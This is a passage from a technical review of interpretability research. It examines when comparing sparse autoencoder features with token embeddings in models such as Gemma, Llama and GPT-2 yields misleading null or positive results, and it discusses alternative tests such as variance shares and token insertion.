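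The effects were larger in later layers. In Gemma 2 2B with GemmaScope, the average change was −0.020 in the first quarter of the layers and −0.262 in the last quarter. Part of this difference is almost automatic, because the detector selects decoder vectors that resemble a token's embedding. In a tied model, subtracting such a vector just before the output is bound to lower that token's score.

To check for this, Cho and colleagues looked for control features with equally high cosines. A typical single-token feature had at most two such controls in Gemma 2 2B, from a dictionary of 16,384 features, and none in the four Llama layers they examined. Single-token features still had significantly larger effects than the closest available controls in eight of nine layers. But the controls had effects too. In layer 1 of Llama 3.1 8B, their average effect was −1.32, against −1.91 for the single-token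 features, even though the controls had far lower cosines.

The SAE families also differ in how many features seem to carry the same word. After removing a feature, Cho and colleagues ranked all tokens by their dot product with the residual stream at the same layer. The feature's token stayed within twice its previous rank for 96% to 98% of LlamaScope features, which suggests that other features also carried the word. The figure was 62% to 71% in the Gemma 2 models with GemmaScope, but 91% in Gemma 3 1B.

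These families differ in model, tokenizer and training data, so Cho and colleagues also compared SAEs on the same model. Removing features from BatchTopK SAEs, a third family, had larger effects than removing GemmaScope features for the same tokens. They expected that the activation function might explain this, but when they compared SAEs that differed in little else, the difference was reversed. They conclude that other parts of the training recipe explain the larger effects. An embedding score from one SAE is therefore a poor predictor of another SAE's score, even for the same model and word.

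### Coherent groups of tokens

A feature for a concept may match several words without singling one out. Liu and Deng allowed for this by asking whether the tokens that best match a feature belong together. They ranked the whole vocabulary twice for each feature, by its encoder–embedding score and by its decoder–unembedding score. A feature passed on either side if it met three criteria:

- its ten best tokens were spelled alike;
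- those tokens had similar embeddings;
- the scores of its hundred best tokens were concentrated on a few of them.

Each cutoff was the median score at one reference layer and was used for all the others. The reference layer was an early one for the encoder–embedding score and one about two thirds of the way through the model for the decoder–unembedding score.

In Llama 3.1 8B, the two pass rates changed in opposite directions with depth. The encoder–embedding rate was very high in the first layers, then dropped quickly and was negligible after the first third of the model. The decoder–unembedding rate began near zero and climbed to more than 50% in the last layer. Around layer 11, where the two curves cross, both were below 1%. Liu and Deng conclude that early features specialise in recognising input tokens and late ones in predicting output tokens.

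In Gemma 2, both pass rates were high at the two ends and lower in the middle. The counts from Cho and colleagues show the same U-shape, probably for the same reason. Because the embeddings are tied and each Gemma feature's encoder and decoder vectors are quite similar, the encoder–embedding score near the output also picks up words that the feature predicts.

The ranking of layers by pass rate changed little when Liu and Deng varied the cutoffs between the 40th and 60th percentiles (the lowest rank correlation with the original was 0.88). They also had another language model judge whether a feature's five best tokens shared a meaning, using only features that had passed all three criteria or failed all three. Its judgments agreed well with their classification, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.83 (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance), but this result does not cover borderline cases.

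The pass rates depend heavily on the cutoffs. For the encoder–embedding score, the ten best tokens needed a mean cosine with one another of 0.28 in Gemma 2 2B and 0.35 in Gemma 2 9B, but only 0.03 in Llama, so the same pass rate in Llama and Gemma doesn't mean equally coherent tokens. The encoder criterion for concentrated scores was also weak. Liu and Deng measured concentration by entropy, which is highest, at ln 100 or 4.605, when all hundred scores are equal. Their encoder cutoffs were between 4.598 and 4.605, so a feature could pass with almost equal scores. Such small differences in entropy can also come from the overall size of the scores, which grows with the length of the vectors.

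Another limitation is that the decoder–unembedding score normalises each decoder vector on its own, which is an approximation. In an appendix, Liu and Deng show that this hardly changes the ranking of features compared with no normalisation, with average rank correlations of about 0.88 to 0.98. But they tested this on features' scores in attention layers, not on their scores against the vocabulary. They also did not compare it with the normalisation that the model applies in real text, which would have required running the model.

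### How common a null result is

These findings make null results normal for features deep in an untied model. After the first third of Llama 3.1 8B, hardly any features have a coherent group of matching input tokens, whether their labels are "fear", "legal language" or "the word *table*". Liu and Deng's search was also broader than the embedding correlation test, because it accepted any coherent group, not only words chosen in advance. A feature that failed their criteria could still have slightly raised scores for fear words, but it would rarely have a strong match. Null results are also common in the middle layers of tied models, though less so.

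The matches could disappear in deep layers because the lexical features do. If deep layers contained only contextual features, a null result there would be correct, but it would add no information beyond the layer number. Neither paper can rule this out, because doing so would require many deep features already known to be lexical. The activation-based criteria of Cho and colleagues found only 16 single-token features beyond layer 1 of GPT-2 small, and the paper doesn't give their cosines. Classifiers trained to recover the current token from each layer's vectors provide better evidence on whether those vectors still encode it.

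The base rate limits what a researcher can conclude. If someone tests the "fear" feature at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B and finds an encoder–embedding score near zero, that score hardly distinguishes the feature from the rest, because nearly every other feature in the layer would have given the same result.

### Positive results from contextual features

A positive result can also mislead. Cho and colleagues' second detector selected two features in layer 22 of Gemma 2 2B, from different SAEs, because their decoder vectors matched the embedding of "al". Neuronpedia automatically labels them "the word et" and "et al. citation abbreviation". The first feature, at least, probably activates on "et", not "al", and predicts "al" as the next token. Its decoder vector matches the embedding of "al" because Gemma's input and output embeddings are tied.

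Contextual features can also match a word because its meaning is present in the text. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) compared class words such as "France" with descriptions that avoid the word, such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower". In most attention heads of Llama 3 8B, the output vector for a class word was closer to the average for its own descriptions than to the averages for other classes. The share of heads where this held ranged from 86% for cartoon characters to 97.6% for animals.

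They then trained SAEs on the descriptions alone, which did not contain the class words. They compared the 32 features most active on an animal class word with the 32 that the class's descriptions activated most often. The two sets shared 15 features for mammals, 22 for birds, 23 for fish and 25 for reptiles.

Saurez and colleagues argue that the architecture makes this necessary. Attention heads and the unembedding read the residual stream through linear maps. Suppose such a map reads a property as w · h, where h is the model's vector in some context. Two contexts with the same value of the property must then give the same product, so the difference between their vectors must be at right angles to w. This is sound, but it only determines the direction in which the model reads the property. For the vector of "France" to point in the direction of the France feature, everything else in that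 vector has to be small. The proof assumes this for words with one dominant meaning, without deriving it.

The feature overlap is also hard to interpret without a baseline. Some features may be active for every animal, or for any short prompt, and Saurez and colleagues don't report how many features a class word shares with descriptions of other classes. The animal material also includes species names, so a lexical feature that responds to "sparrow", "eagle" and "bird" would contribute to the overlap for birds.

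The emotion data from Saurez and colleagues are a better guide to the "fear" example because they consist of sentences about emotional situations. The researchers assigned each sentence to whichever of six emotion words had the best-matching vector. This was correct for 52% of sentences with the best attention head in Llama 3 8B, but for only 17% with the best head in GPT-2 small, which is about what guessing would give. In the larger model, then, the representations of an emotion word and of a sentence conveying that emotion only partly overlap.

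These experiments used vectors the model had already processed, not raw token embeddings. The closest equivalent in the embedding correlation test is to compare the feature with each token's average activation at the feature's own layer. This avoids some of the null results that raw embeddings give in deep layers. But a feature that responds to frightening situations could match the average for the word "fear" about as well as a detector for the word would, so a positive result would not show that the feature is lexical.

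## Why a lexical feature can give a near-zero result

The embedding correlation test works only if a feature that detects a word has a vector pointing towards that word's embedding. A feature can detect a word perfectly without meeting this condition. Its vector may point partly towards the embeddings of many words, or the model may move the word's representation away from the direction of its embedding. A word that the tokenizer splits has no embedding of its own. The result can also be near zero because the researcher compared the wrong vectors or used an unsuitable measure of the angle between them.

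### Features that detect many words

Suppose a feature responds equally to k words, and their embeddings v₁ to vₖ have length 1 and are orthogonal to one another. The feature's direction, also scaled to length 1, is then

f = (v₁ + … + vₖ) / √k

When we take the dot product of f with one of these embeddings, the others contribute nothing, so the cosine is the 1/√k mentioned earlier, or 0.1 for 100 words. This is below the best random match in GPT-2 small's vocabulary, so the feature's nearest tokens might include none of the 100 words it detects.

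Comparing f with the average embedding of several of its words gives a stronger signal than comparing it with one word's embedding. The average of m orthogonal unit vectors has length 1/√m, while its dot product with f is still 1/√k, so the cosine is √(m/k). With ten of the hundred words, the cosine is 0.32. Averaging the ten separate cosines gives only 0.1.

This works only if the researcher picks words that the feature detects. If the list has n words and the feature detects m of them, the cosine with the list's average is m/√(nk). For example, detecting three words in a list of twelve gives a cosine of 0.09.

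Real words for one concept have similar embeddings, which helps the test. If the k embeddings have an average cosine of ρ with one another, the feature's average cosine with them rises to

√((1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k)

For 100 words and a ρ of 0.1, this is 0.33, so a detector for 100 related fear words would be much easier to find than one for 100 unrelated words.

A single SAE feature often responds to several words. In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) found that the most common tokens in GPT-2 small tend to have their own features, while rarer tokens share a feature, usually with tokens of similar meaning. Each feature responded to fewer tokens in larger SAEs, so the same word may give a null result in a small SAE and a clear match in a large one.

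### How the first layers rewrite embeddings

A model can also preserve a token's identity while changing the direction that represents it. Suppose a token has the two-dimensional embedding e = (1, 0), and a layer applies a rotation R that turns every vector by 90 degrees. The token's vector becomes Re = (0, 1). A feature with direction (0, 1) detects the token, but its cosine similarity with e is zero.

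The same construction works in any even number of dimensions. In GPT-2 small, the 768 coordinates can be divided into 384 pairs, and a rotation R can replace each pair (a, b) with (−b, a). Each pair then contributes −ab + ba = 0 to the dot product of the old and new vectors, so every token's new vector is orthogonal to its embedding. R preserves the lengths of the token vectors and the angles between them, so the tokens remain exactly as distinguishable as before. If e is the embedding of "table", a feature with the encoder vector Re and a high enough threshold would fire only on "table" and still score exactly zero against e.

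The activation–projection correlation would also fail. Before the threshold is applied, the feature's response to a token depends on how similar the token's embedding is to that of "table". But the test's prediction depends on the embedding's similarity to the rotated vector, and the two similarities are generally unrelated.

A lexical feature can give a null result even when the token embedding e remains in the residual stream. Transformer layers add to the stream rather than replace it, so fully rotating e to Re would require a layer to write Re − e, cancelling the original embedding. Suppose instead that a layer leaves e in place and adds an orthogonal vector g that also identifies the token. If g is three times as long as e, the cosine between their sum and e is 1/√(1 + 3²), or 0.32. If g is ten times as long, the cosine is 0.10. A feature that reads only g has a cosine of zero with e,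 however much of e remains.

The first MLP layer is well suited to writing such a vector. It takes the dot product of its input with each row of a weight matrix, applies a nonlinear function that suppresses most of the low results, and uses the function's outputs to weight a sum of output vectors. In GPT-2, if attention brings in nothing from other positions, the first MLP's output depends only on the token and, to some degree, its position. The layer then works as a second lookup table, with a new vector for each token.

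*Copy Suppression* (2023), a study of one attention head in GPT-2 small, calls this new vector the effective embedding. To test whether later layers still depended on the original token embedding, the researchers subtracted it from the residual stream just after the first MLP layer. Over 3,000 web documents, the model's average prediction loss fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044. Later layers of GPT-2 small thus seem to get a token's identity almost entirely from elsewhere, so there is little reason to expect a word detector there to align with the raw embedding.

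Tied embeddings may explain the slight improvement. A tied model uses the same embeddings for input and output, so a token embedding that stays in the residual stream until the output raises the score for predicting that token again. Words rarely repeat immediately, so training pushes the model to move the token's identity elsewhere. This pressure is weaker in an untied model, so the result for GPT-2 small may not carry over to Llama.

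Unlike a rotation, the rewriting can also change which tokens are similar. *Kronecker Embeddings* reports that in a small model with ordinary token embeddings, the first two layers replaced similarities of word form and meaning with similarities based on which words occur together. Larger models may behave differently, according to the paper.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, make a more general objection. Researchers often carry a direction unchanged from one layer to another because both layers have the same number of dimensions, but that alone doesn't make their coordinates comparable. Yao and colleagues argue that the comparison needs an explicit map between the layers. The residual stream gives some grounds for comparing layers directly, since its contents stay in place unless a layer cancels them, but how much of the embedding a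 given feature still reads has to be measured.

### Words that the tokenizer splits

A word that the tokenizer splits, such as "apprehension", has no whole-word vector except the one the model assembles. In *From Tokens to Words*, Guy Kaplan and three colleagues took the vector at a split word's last token in Llama 2 7B and inserted it into a new prompt with an instruction to repeat the word. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model produced the full word in up to 64% of cases, although it had never received such vectors as input in training. For 77.4% of the words, the vector from at least one layer worked. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that the model has an "inner lexicon" larger than the tokenizer's vocabulary, though the words for which no layer's vector worked may not be in it.

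They also split ordinary single-token words, such as "cats" into "ca" and "ts", so that they could compare the vector the model assembled from the pieces with the word's real embedding. From layer 8 on, the input embedding closest to the last piece's vector was usually that of the whole word. The share of words for which this was true peaked at more than 80% in layer 15, then declined.

In the second result, a word's vector in the middle of Llama 2 7B still has a higher cosine with its own input embedding than with any other. This counts against the idea that models always rotate embeddings too far to be matched with the originals. But the closest of 32,000 embeddings need not have a high cosine. In 4,096 dimensions, the closest of that many random vectors has a cosine of only about 0.07, so a cosine of 0.1 could be enough. The experiment also compared the whole vector at a position, and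 a feature may read a part of it unrelated to the embedding.

Comparing the feature with the embeddings of the pieces would not solve the problem. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024), Sheridan Feucht and three colleagues found that the last position of a multi-token word, name or other multi-word expression loses information about the preceding tokens in early layers. Kaplan and colleagues found a related attention pattern, in which the last piece attended unusually strongly to the preceding piece in layers 1 and 2 and mostly less than usual in later layers.

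Much of the assembled vector comes from the MLP layers. Kaplan and colleagues split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing" and identified the MLP outputs that matched the whole word, which came from about 5% of the layers. When they set those outputs to zero, the share of words they could recover fell from 85% to 18%. Setting the same number of randomly chosen MLP outputs to zero had little effect.

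Busigin and Pinter later showed that three attention heads in layer 1 of Llama 2 7B carry most of the information from the first piece of a split word to the second. Their outputs had a mean cosine of only 0.053 with the whole word's embedding, compared with −0.01 for the other heads. Yet copying these three outputs from a successful run into a failed one closed 39% of the gap between the runs. In the invented "fear" example, a cosine of 0.053 would barely exceed the limit of 0.05 for a negligible effect. The heads' outputs are not SAE features, but the result shows that a small cosine with an embedding does not imply a small role in representing the word.

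Models differ widely in how many layers they take to assemble a word. Busigin and Pinter measured the first layer at which copying the residual stream closed 80% of the gap. For words split into two pieces, this was layer 2 in Llama 2 7B and layer 7 in GPT-2 XL. For words split into four, it was layer 5 in Llama 2 7B and layer 17 in GPT-2 XL. The twelve models they tested divided mainly by how they encode position. Models that give attention direct access to the distance between tokens assembled words in earlier layers than models that learn a vector for each absolute position. A researcher who tests a feature for a split word at layer 5 of a model like GPT-2 XL may be testing it before the model has finished assembling the word.

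### The choice of vectors and of inner product

Even for a single-token word in an early layer, the score depends on which vectors the researcher compares. A feature's encoder vector has to separate it from similar features, so it points in a somewhat different direction from the decoder vector. Suppose the decoder vectors d₁ and d₂ of two word features have length 1 and a cosine of 0.6. The first feature needs an encoder vector orthogonal to d₂, such as d₁ − 0.6d₂, to detect its word without responding to the second. This vector has a cosine of 0.8 with d₁.

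The choice of vector matters more in early layers of Gemma 2 9B, where the cosine between a feature's encoder and decoder vectors averages 0.55. Suppose a feature's encoder vector has a cosine of 0.3 with a word's embedding, and the part of its decoder vector that doesn't lie along the encoder vector is unrelated to that embedding. The decoder vector's cosine with the embedding will then be 0.55 × 0.3, or about 0.17, so a researcher who uses only the decoder would lose almost half the signal. Mistakenly using the output embedding in an untied model can remove nearly all of it, since a token's input and output vectors may be almost orthogonal.

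Yao and colleagues point out that vectors for reading and writing also transform differently when the coordinates change. For example, a written vector v = (1, 1) and a reading vector w = (1, 1) have a dot product of 2 and a cosine of 1. If the first axis is stretched by a factor of ten and the second is shrunk by the same factor, the written vector becomes (10, 0.1), and the reading vector has to become (0.1, 10) to keep the readout the same. The readout, which is the dot product, is still 2, but the cosine has fallen to 0.02.

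A change of coordinates would affect the scores in the embedding test differently. The model writes token embeddings into the residual stream and encoder vectors read from it, so their dot product would stay the same. So would the decoder–unembedding score, which also pairs a vector written to the stream with one that reads from it. The decoder–embedding score compares two written vectors, so it depends on the choice of inner product, the rule for measuring lengths and angles. A real model does not allow arbitrary stretching, because its normalisation steps depend on ordinary length, but that does not make ordinary cosine the best measure of whether two vectors have related meanings.

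Kiho Park, Yo Joong Choe and Victor Veitch proposed a different measure in 2024, the causal inner product. They start from the model's last step, where the score of a token y after a text x is λ(x) · γ(y), where λ(x) is the final vector for the text and γ(y) is the token's unembedding vector. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) restates their definition, under which a concept has a direction in the unembedding space if changing the concept always moves γ along that direction. For example, changing male to female would move γ from the vector for "king" to the vector for "queen".

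The scores do not determine which inner product to use within the unembedding space. Multiplying every γ(y) by an invertible matrix A and every λ(x) by A⁻ᵀ leaves all the scores the same but can change the angles between the γ vectors. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses this freedom to place texts and tokens in one shared space.

Park and colleagues choose an inner product that makes causally separable concepts orthogonal. These are concepts that can vary independently, such as a word's gender and its language. One version is

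⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ Σ⁻¹ b

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors over the vocabulary. This equals the ordinary dot product after whitening, which multiplies each vector by Σ^(−1/2), as *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) explains. Whitening rescales the space so that the unembedding vectors vary equally in all directions.

Whitening the vectors before comparing them can turn a null result into a match. Suppose the unembedding vectors have a standard deviation of 4 along one axis and 1 along another, with no correlation between the two. The vectors (4, 1) and (−1, 4) have an ordinary cosine of zero. Whitening here divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, which gives (1, 1) and (−0.25, 4), with a cosine of 0.66.

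A match after whitening is not automatically more trustworthy than one before it. Yao and colleagues cite an objection by Golechha and others that concepts can come out nearly orthogonal just because the space has many dimensions, and that whitening can also produce this result. The causal inner product comes from the model's output, so applying it to input embeddings or to a feature in a middle layer needs a further argument. It also adds another choice to the analysis, so researchers who use it should settle that choice before the test and whiten the control words in the same way.

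### Better references than the raw embedding

Averaging a token's activations at the feature's own layer avoids the problem of rewritten embeddings. If a word's vector has a fixed part of length 1 and an unrelated contextual part of length 3, a single occurrence has a cosine of 0.32 with the fixed part. Averaging over 100 independent contexts shrinks the contextual part to 0.3 and raises the cosine to 0.96. Rare words may not occur often enough for this to work.

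Averaging cannot remove context that usually accompanies a word, so a contextual fear feature can match the average for "afraid". Suppose a direction for frightening situations is active in 80% of texts containing "afraid" and 2% of texts overall. Subtracting the overall average still leaves 78% of that direction's usual strength in the average for "afraid", however many texts the researcher adds.

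Researchers can avoid this problem by showing the model the word alone, after only the marker that opens a text. This also works for words split into several tokens, because they can enter all the pieces and take the vector at the last one. Dooms and Wilhelm compared such vectors with those at the end of 38,000 prompts in several models. At every layer, the vector at the end of a prompt had a high cosine with the vector for the prompt's last token shown alone, and that token's vector was often nearly the closest in the vocabulary. The ranking is better evidence than the high cosine, because a direction shared by all tokens could produce a high cosine and they do not mention subtracting the mean vector.

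Word detectors do not match these references perfectly either. The blog post accompanying the paper, also called *Tokenized SAEs*, reports mean cosine similarities of about 0.2 to 0.4 between the weights of single-token features and the vectors for tokens shown alone, in layer 8 of GPT-2 small. The post attributes the low values partly to features that cover related tokens, such as "cat" and "Cat". It also mentions token averages as an alternative starting point for the lookup table but reports no thorough test of them.

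A word on its own is also an unusual input. An ambiguous word such as "table" gets one vector for both of its senses, and some features need a little context before they respond. *Copy Suppression* kept the word in its original text but blocked attention to everything except the word itself and the opening marker. It then tested how well this context-free vector could replace the real one as input to the attention head under study. The head's attention to the selected words fell by a median of 0.06, from an average of 0.21. When the effective embedding was used instead, the median fall was 0.09. The context-free vector was the better substitute, but it still left out something that the head uses.

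A learned linear map takes the opposite approach and translates the feature's layer back into the embedding space. For vocabulary tokens shown alone, Kaplan and colleagues fitted a map T from each token's vector hₜ at a given layer to its embedding vₜ by minimising

Σₜ ‖T hₜ − vₜ‖²

They first scaled all the vectors to a common length, then restricted T to rotations and reflections. For the embedding test, the researcher would then compute the cosine between T dᵢ and vₜ. In the 90-degree rotation example, T would be the reverse rotation, and the null result would become a perfect match.

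Kaplan and colleagues used their maps to add split words to Llama 2 7B's vocabulary. On Wikipedia text, the model predicted the new tokens correctly 17.1% of the time, compared with 7.1% when the researchers started from the average embedding of the pieces. Part of this success may come from the short training run that followed the mapping.

No linear map can fully reverse a nonlinear MLP layer, so a lexical feature may still give a null result after mapping. An unrestricted map fitted to fewer words than the vectors have dimensions can usually match those words perfectly, even if the two spaces are unrelated, so the researcher should check it on words left out of the fitting. The same rotation works for both encoder and decoder vectors, but an unrestricted map has to treat them differently because stretching an axis changes reading and writing vectors in different ways.

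### Matches without detection

In a tied model, the opposite error is also possible. For example, the feature that matches the embedding of "al" probably activates on "et". Similarly, a feature that is active at "so" in "She was so" and promotes "afraid" would match the embedding of "afraid", but it may be inactive when that word appears.

The mistake may not show up in the encoder–embedding score. If the decoder vector has a cosine of 0.3 with the embedding and 0.8 with the encoder vector, the encoder vector's cosine with the embedding will typically be about 0.24.

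Liu and Deng confirmed that features whose decoder vectors match a coherent group of output tokens affect those tokens. In Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, they set such features to zero in the prompts that activated them most strongly. For comparison, they removed another feature that was active at the same position and had a decoder vector of similar length, but matched no coherent group. In 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer, removing the matching feature changed its top token's output score more. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the comparison features. Such tests cannot show which input words activate a feature.

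### How far a null result moves the odds

A null result favours the compositional reading only if compositional features produce null results more often than lexical ones do. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

odds after = odds before × P(null | compositional) / P(null | lexical)

The odds here compare the feature being compositional with it being lexical, ignoring other possibilities. Suppose that at some deep layer a compositional feature gives a null result with probability 0.99 and a lexical one with probability 0.95. These values are assumptions, but they fit a layer where almost no features match an embedding. The likelihood ratio is 1.04, so for a researcher who started with even odds, a null result would raise the probability that the feature is compositional from 50% to only 51%.

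If lexical features give a null result with probability 0.10, the likelihood ratio is 9.9, and a null result raises a 50% prior that the feature is compositional to 91%. The probability might be that low in the first layer, where word detectors still match their embeddings. But a 50% prior would not be sensible for an SAE that reads the residual stream before any attention, because no feature there can be compositional.

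Repeating the test at the deep layer would not help much. Moving even odds to 91% would take 56 independent null results, each with a ratio of 1.04. Tests of one feature with different word lists or scores are far from independent, because a rewritten embedding can produce a null result in all of them.

The positive controls described earlier give an estimate of how likely a lexical feature is to produce a null result. If 19 out of 20 controls do, the estimate is 0.95, though with so few controls the true value could be as low as 0.75. Even at 0.75, a null result would raise the probability that a feature is not lexical from 50% to only 57%.

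## Tests that change the words of the input

A researcher can also look at when a feature activates rather than at its direction. A feature that detects a word still activates when the word appears, however far the model has moved the word's vector from its embedding. These tests therefore avoid the main cause of misleading null results, though they can go wrong in other ways.

### How much the current token explains

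A table with one value per token is enough to predict the activation of a feature that detects single tokens. To see how nearly this holds for a given feature, the researcher runs the model over a large sample of text and averages the feature's activation f over all occurrences of each token. The share of the feature's variance that the token explains is

Var(E[f | token]) / Var(f)

where E[f | token] is the average activation on a given token. The numerator measures how much these averages differ between tokens, with common tokens counting for more, and the denominator measures how much the activation varies altogether. The share is 1 if the token fixes the activation completely and 0 if the average is the same on every token.

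Suppose a text consists of two equally common tokens. A feature averages 4 on one and 0 on the other, and its variance within each token is 1. The overall average is 2, so each token's average lies 2 away from it and the variance between tokens is 2² = 4. Adding the variance within tokens gives a total of 4 + 1 = 5. The current token's share of the total variance is therefore 4/5, or 0.8. The remaining 0.2 comes from other sources, such as the surrounding words or the position in the text.

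Rare tokens inflate the estimate because the average for a token that occurs only once equals its one activation, so the table seems to predict that activation perfectly. Even for a feature that is unrelated to the current token, a sample of N positions with T different tokens gives an expected share of (T − 1)/(N − 1). With 10,000 tokens in 100,000 positions, this is about 0.1. The researcher can avoid the problem by computing the averages on one half of the text and testing how well they predict activations in the other half.

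A compositional feature can still have a high share. Suppose a binary feature is active only on one rare token, which makes up a small fraction p of the text, and is active on a fraction q of that token's occurrences. The variance between tokens is then about pq² and the total variance about pq, so the share is about q. For example, a feature might be active on "afraid" only where the text says that someone is afraid. If 90% of the occurrences are like this, the share is about 0.9, even though the feature distinguishes "afraid" from "not afraid". The occurrences that the table predicts badly are therefore worth reading.

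A low share can also be misleading. A feature for the split word "Libertarian" is active on "arian" only after "Libert", so the current token explains little. Averaging the feature's activation for each sequence of two tokens solves this. Using longer sequences can only raise the true share, but most of them occur only once in any sample, which soon leaves nothing to average.

The share also measures association, not cause. A feature active throughout legal documents has a share above zero because words such as "plaintiff" rarely occur in other documents.

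### What short sequences activate

Dooms and Wilhelm measured a quantity related to this share by running GPT-2 small on short sequences in isolation. In a public SAE for layer 8, 76% of the features activated on at least one token shown alone. For 66% of those, or about half of all features, at least one such token also matched what activated the feature in longer texts. Dooms and Wilhelm estimate that 35% to 45% of features in SAEs like this one mainly reconstruct common single tokens, and that almost 70% reconstruct common pairs. When they labelled the first 21 features by hand, they described 13 as a single token or a set of tokens.

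Longer sequences matter more in deeper layers. Dooms and Wilhelm took the text that activated each feature most strongly and fed the model only the last token, then the last two, and so on, until the feature became active. Short endings were always enough in layer 5, while some features in layer 10 needed longer ones.

Some features in layer 8 did not respond to any of the 212,000 most common sequences of up to six tokens. The paper calls them a minority and describes their behaviour as semantically more interesting. The *Tokenized SAEs* blog post gives their share as about 24%, but the paper gives that figure for features that no single token activates, so the share that none of these sequences activates is probably smaller.

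These features are better candidates for compositional encoding than the rest, but other explanations are possible. The post notes that a feature may ignore isolated tokens because it depends on position in the text. It also describes a feature in one of the researchers' own SAEs that is active only when the last token has appeared earlier, so it depends on context without representing any meaning.

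The current token remains easy to identify in these layers. In the discussion below the post, the researchers report comparing the vector at the end of a 128-token text with one learned vector for each token in the vocabulary. In layers 5 to 10 of GPT-2 small, the closest learned vector was that of the actual last token in 88% to 98% of cases. So, at least in this model, the scarcity of matches with token embeddings in deeper layers does not mean that information about the current token is lost.

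How many features are lexical also depends on how the SAE is trained. Some short sequences are more than a million times as common as others, so an SAE can reduce its average error by devoting features to the common ones. Dooms and Wilhelm removed much of this incentive by adding a learned vector w(t) for the current token t to the reconstruction:

x̂ = c + Σᵢ zᵢ dᵢ + w(t)

Fewer than 5% of the features in the resulting SAEs activated on any single token. The researchers also rated 20 features from each SAE, without knowing which SAE they came from, on a scale from 1 (single tokens) to 5 (deep meaning). For one SAE design, the average rose from 1.7 to 3.0. The researchers acknowledge that 20 features is a small sample. But the model was the same in both cases, so a high proportion of lexical features in an SAE does not show that the model represents little else.

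An SAE trained on a transformer with random weights is a useful control. The transformer has learned nothing, but its residual stream still carries information about the current token and, through attention, about earlier ones. The SAE should therefore find features for frequent tokens, and perhaps for frequent neighbours. If these features have much the same variance shares as those from the trained model, the shares reflect the statistics of text rather than what the trained model has learned. This control can only compare whole populations of features, because a single feature has no counterpart in the random model.

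How the model is randomised affects the comparison. If the researcher keeps the trained embeddings and randomises only the layers, related words still have similar vectors, so a feature that responds to several fear words could appear without any learned computation in the layers. If the random layers add much shorter vectors than the trained ones, the residual stream stays close to the embeddings and the control features look too lexical.

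### Inserting a feature's tokens into other text

To find out whether certain tokens cause a feature to activate, a researcher can insert them into unrelated text. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, George Ma and three colleagues did this with supposed reasoning features. They first took 1,000 passages of worked reasoning and 1,000 of ordinary web text, each cut to 64 tokens, and recorded each feature's highest activation in each passage. They then selected the 100 features with the largest difference between the two groups, measured by Cohen's d, which is the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation within the groups.

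For each candidate feature, they listed the tokens, token pairs and token triples with the highest average activation in the reasoning passages. They used eight methods to insert three of the tokens, two of the pairs or one of the triples into 500 web passages, and compared the results with unaltered web passages. They classified each feature by the method with the largest effect. The shares below cover the 14 main settings, which combine two Gemma 3 models and a DeepSeek model with different layers and reasoning datasets.

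| Effect of the insertion | Class | Share of candidates |
|---|---|---|
| d of 0.8 or more | token-driven | 23–66% |
| d from 0.5 to 0.8 | partially token-driven | 6–16% |
| d from 0.2 to 0.5 | weakly token-driven | 14–25% |
| d below 0.2, or not significant | context-dependent | 10–55% |

Ma and colleagues report that 45% to 90% of candidates responded across 22 configurations, but that range holds only for the 14 main ones. Across all 22, it is 43% to 96%. These figures combine the first three classes, so they include weak responses. At an effect size (d) of 0.2, two bell-shaped distributions still overlap by 92%. Large effects were much rarer in Gemma 2, at 1% to 8% of candidates.

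Very few of the weak responses can be chance results of choosing the best of eight methods. With 500 passages in each group, the standard error of d is about 0.06, so a d of 0.2 is more than three standard errors from zero.

How closely the inserted tokens reproduce the effect of real reasoning text depends on whether one compares mean or median activations. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 12B, the candidate features' mean activation was 417 on web text, 550 after insertion and 558 on reasoning text, so by the mean, inserting a few tokens closed almost the whole gap. The medians were 26, 69 and 144, so by the median, insertion closed only about a third of it. A few features with very high activations probably dominate the means.

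Inserting tokens can make a contextual feature look lexical. A triple such as "let me reconsider" already contains some context, and three separate tokens can form a phrase when placed together at the start of a passage. That placement was the most effective method for 70% of features in that layer. Comparing the result with unaltered text cannot separate the effect of these particular tokens from the effect of disrupting the passage, so a further control would insert equally unusual tokens that belong to other features. Insertion also shows only that the tokens are sufficient to activate a feature, which might respond to reasoning without them as well.

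The opposite error affects detectors of common words. Because a passage's score is its highest activation, adding "so" to a passage that already contains it does not raise the score of a feature for "so". If most of the web passages already contain the word, the test would class this purely lexical feature as context-dependent.

### Rewriting a passage without its cues

For each context-dependent feature, Ma and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, look for exceptions. They gave it the feature's top tokens and several passages that activated the feature, and it proposed a pattern the feature might be detecting. It then wrote passages that contained the pattern but no reasoning, and paraphrased the original reasoning. A passage without reasoning counted as an exception if it reached more than half of the feature's highest activation on the reasoning samples, and a paraphrase counted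 if it stayed below 5% of that maximum. The search ended after three exceptions of each kind or after ten rounds.

None of the 248 features tested in the main settings qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. One feature in Gemma 3 4B was active on passages that solve a problem one part at a time. It was also active on a passage about someone wrapping plates "separately" and cups "individually" before a move, but not on a paraphrase that worked out a time difference without such words.

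These failures do not show that the features are lexical. Gemini's descriptions often involve combinations of words, such as "I" with "need" or "should" and a word like "first". A feature that responds to such a combination is contextual, even if it detects reasoning poorly. Some of the exceptions are also debatable. For example, a person who explains how to pack china step by step is arguably making a plan.

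The standard is also very strict. Gemini wrote five passages of each kind per round, so it could make 50 attempts at each kind of exception for a single feature. A feature that behaved correctly on 90% of such passages would still produce at least three exceptions in 50 independent attempts about nine times out of ten. To measure a feature's reliability, a researcher would need a fixed set of paraphrases, written without seeing the feature's activations, and would report the proportion on which the feature stays active.

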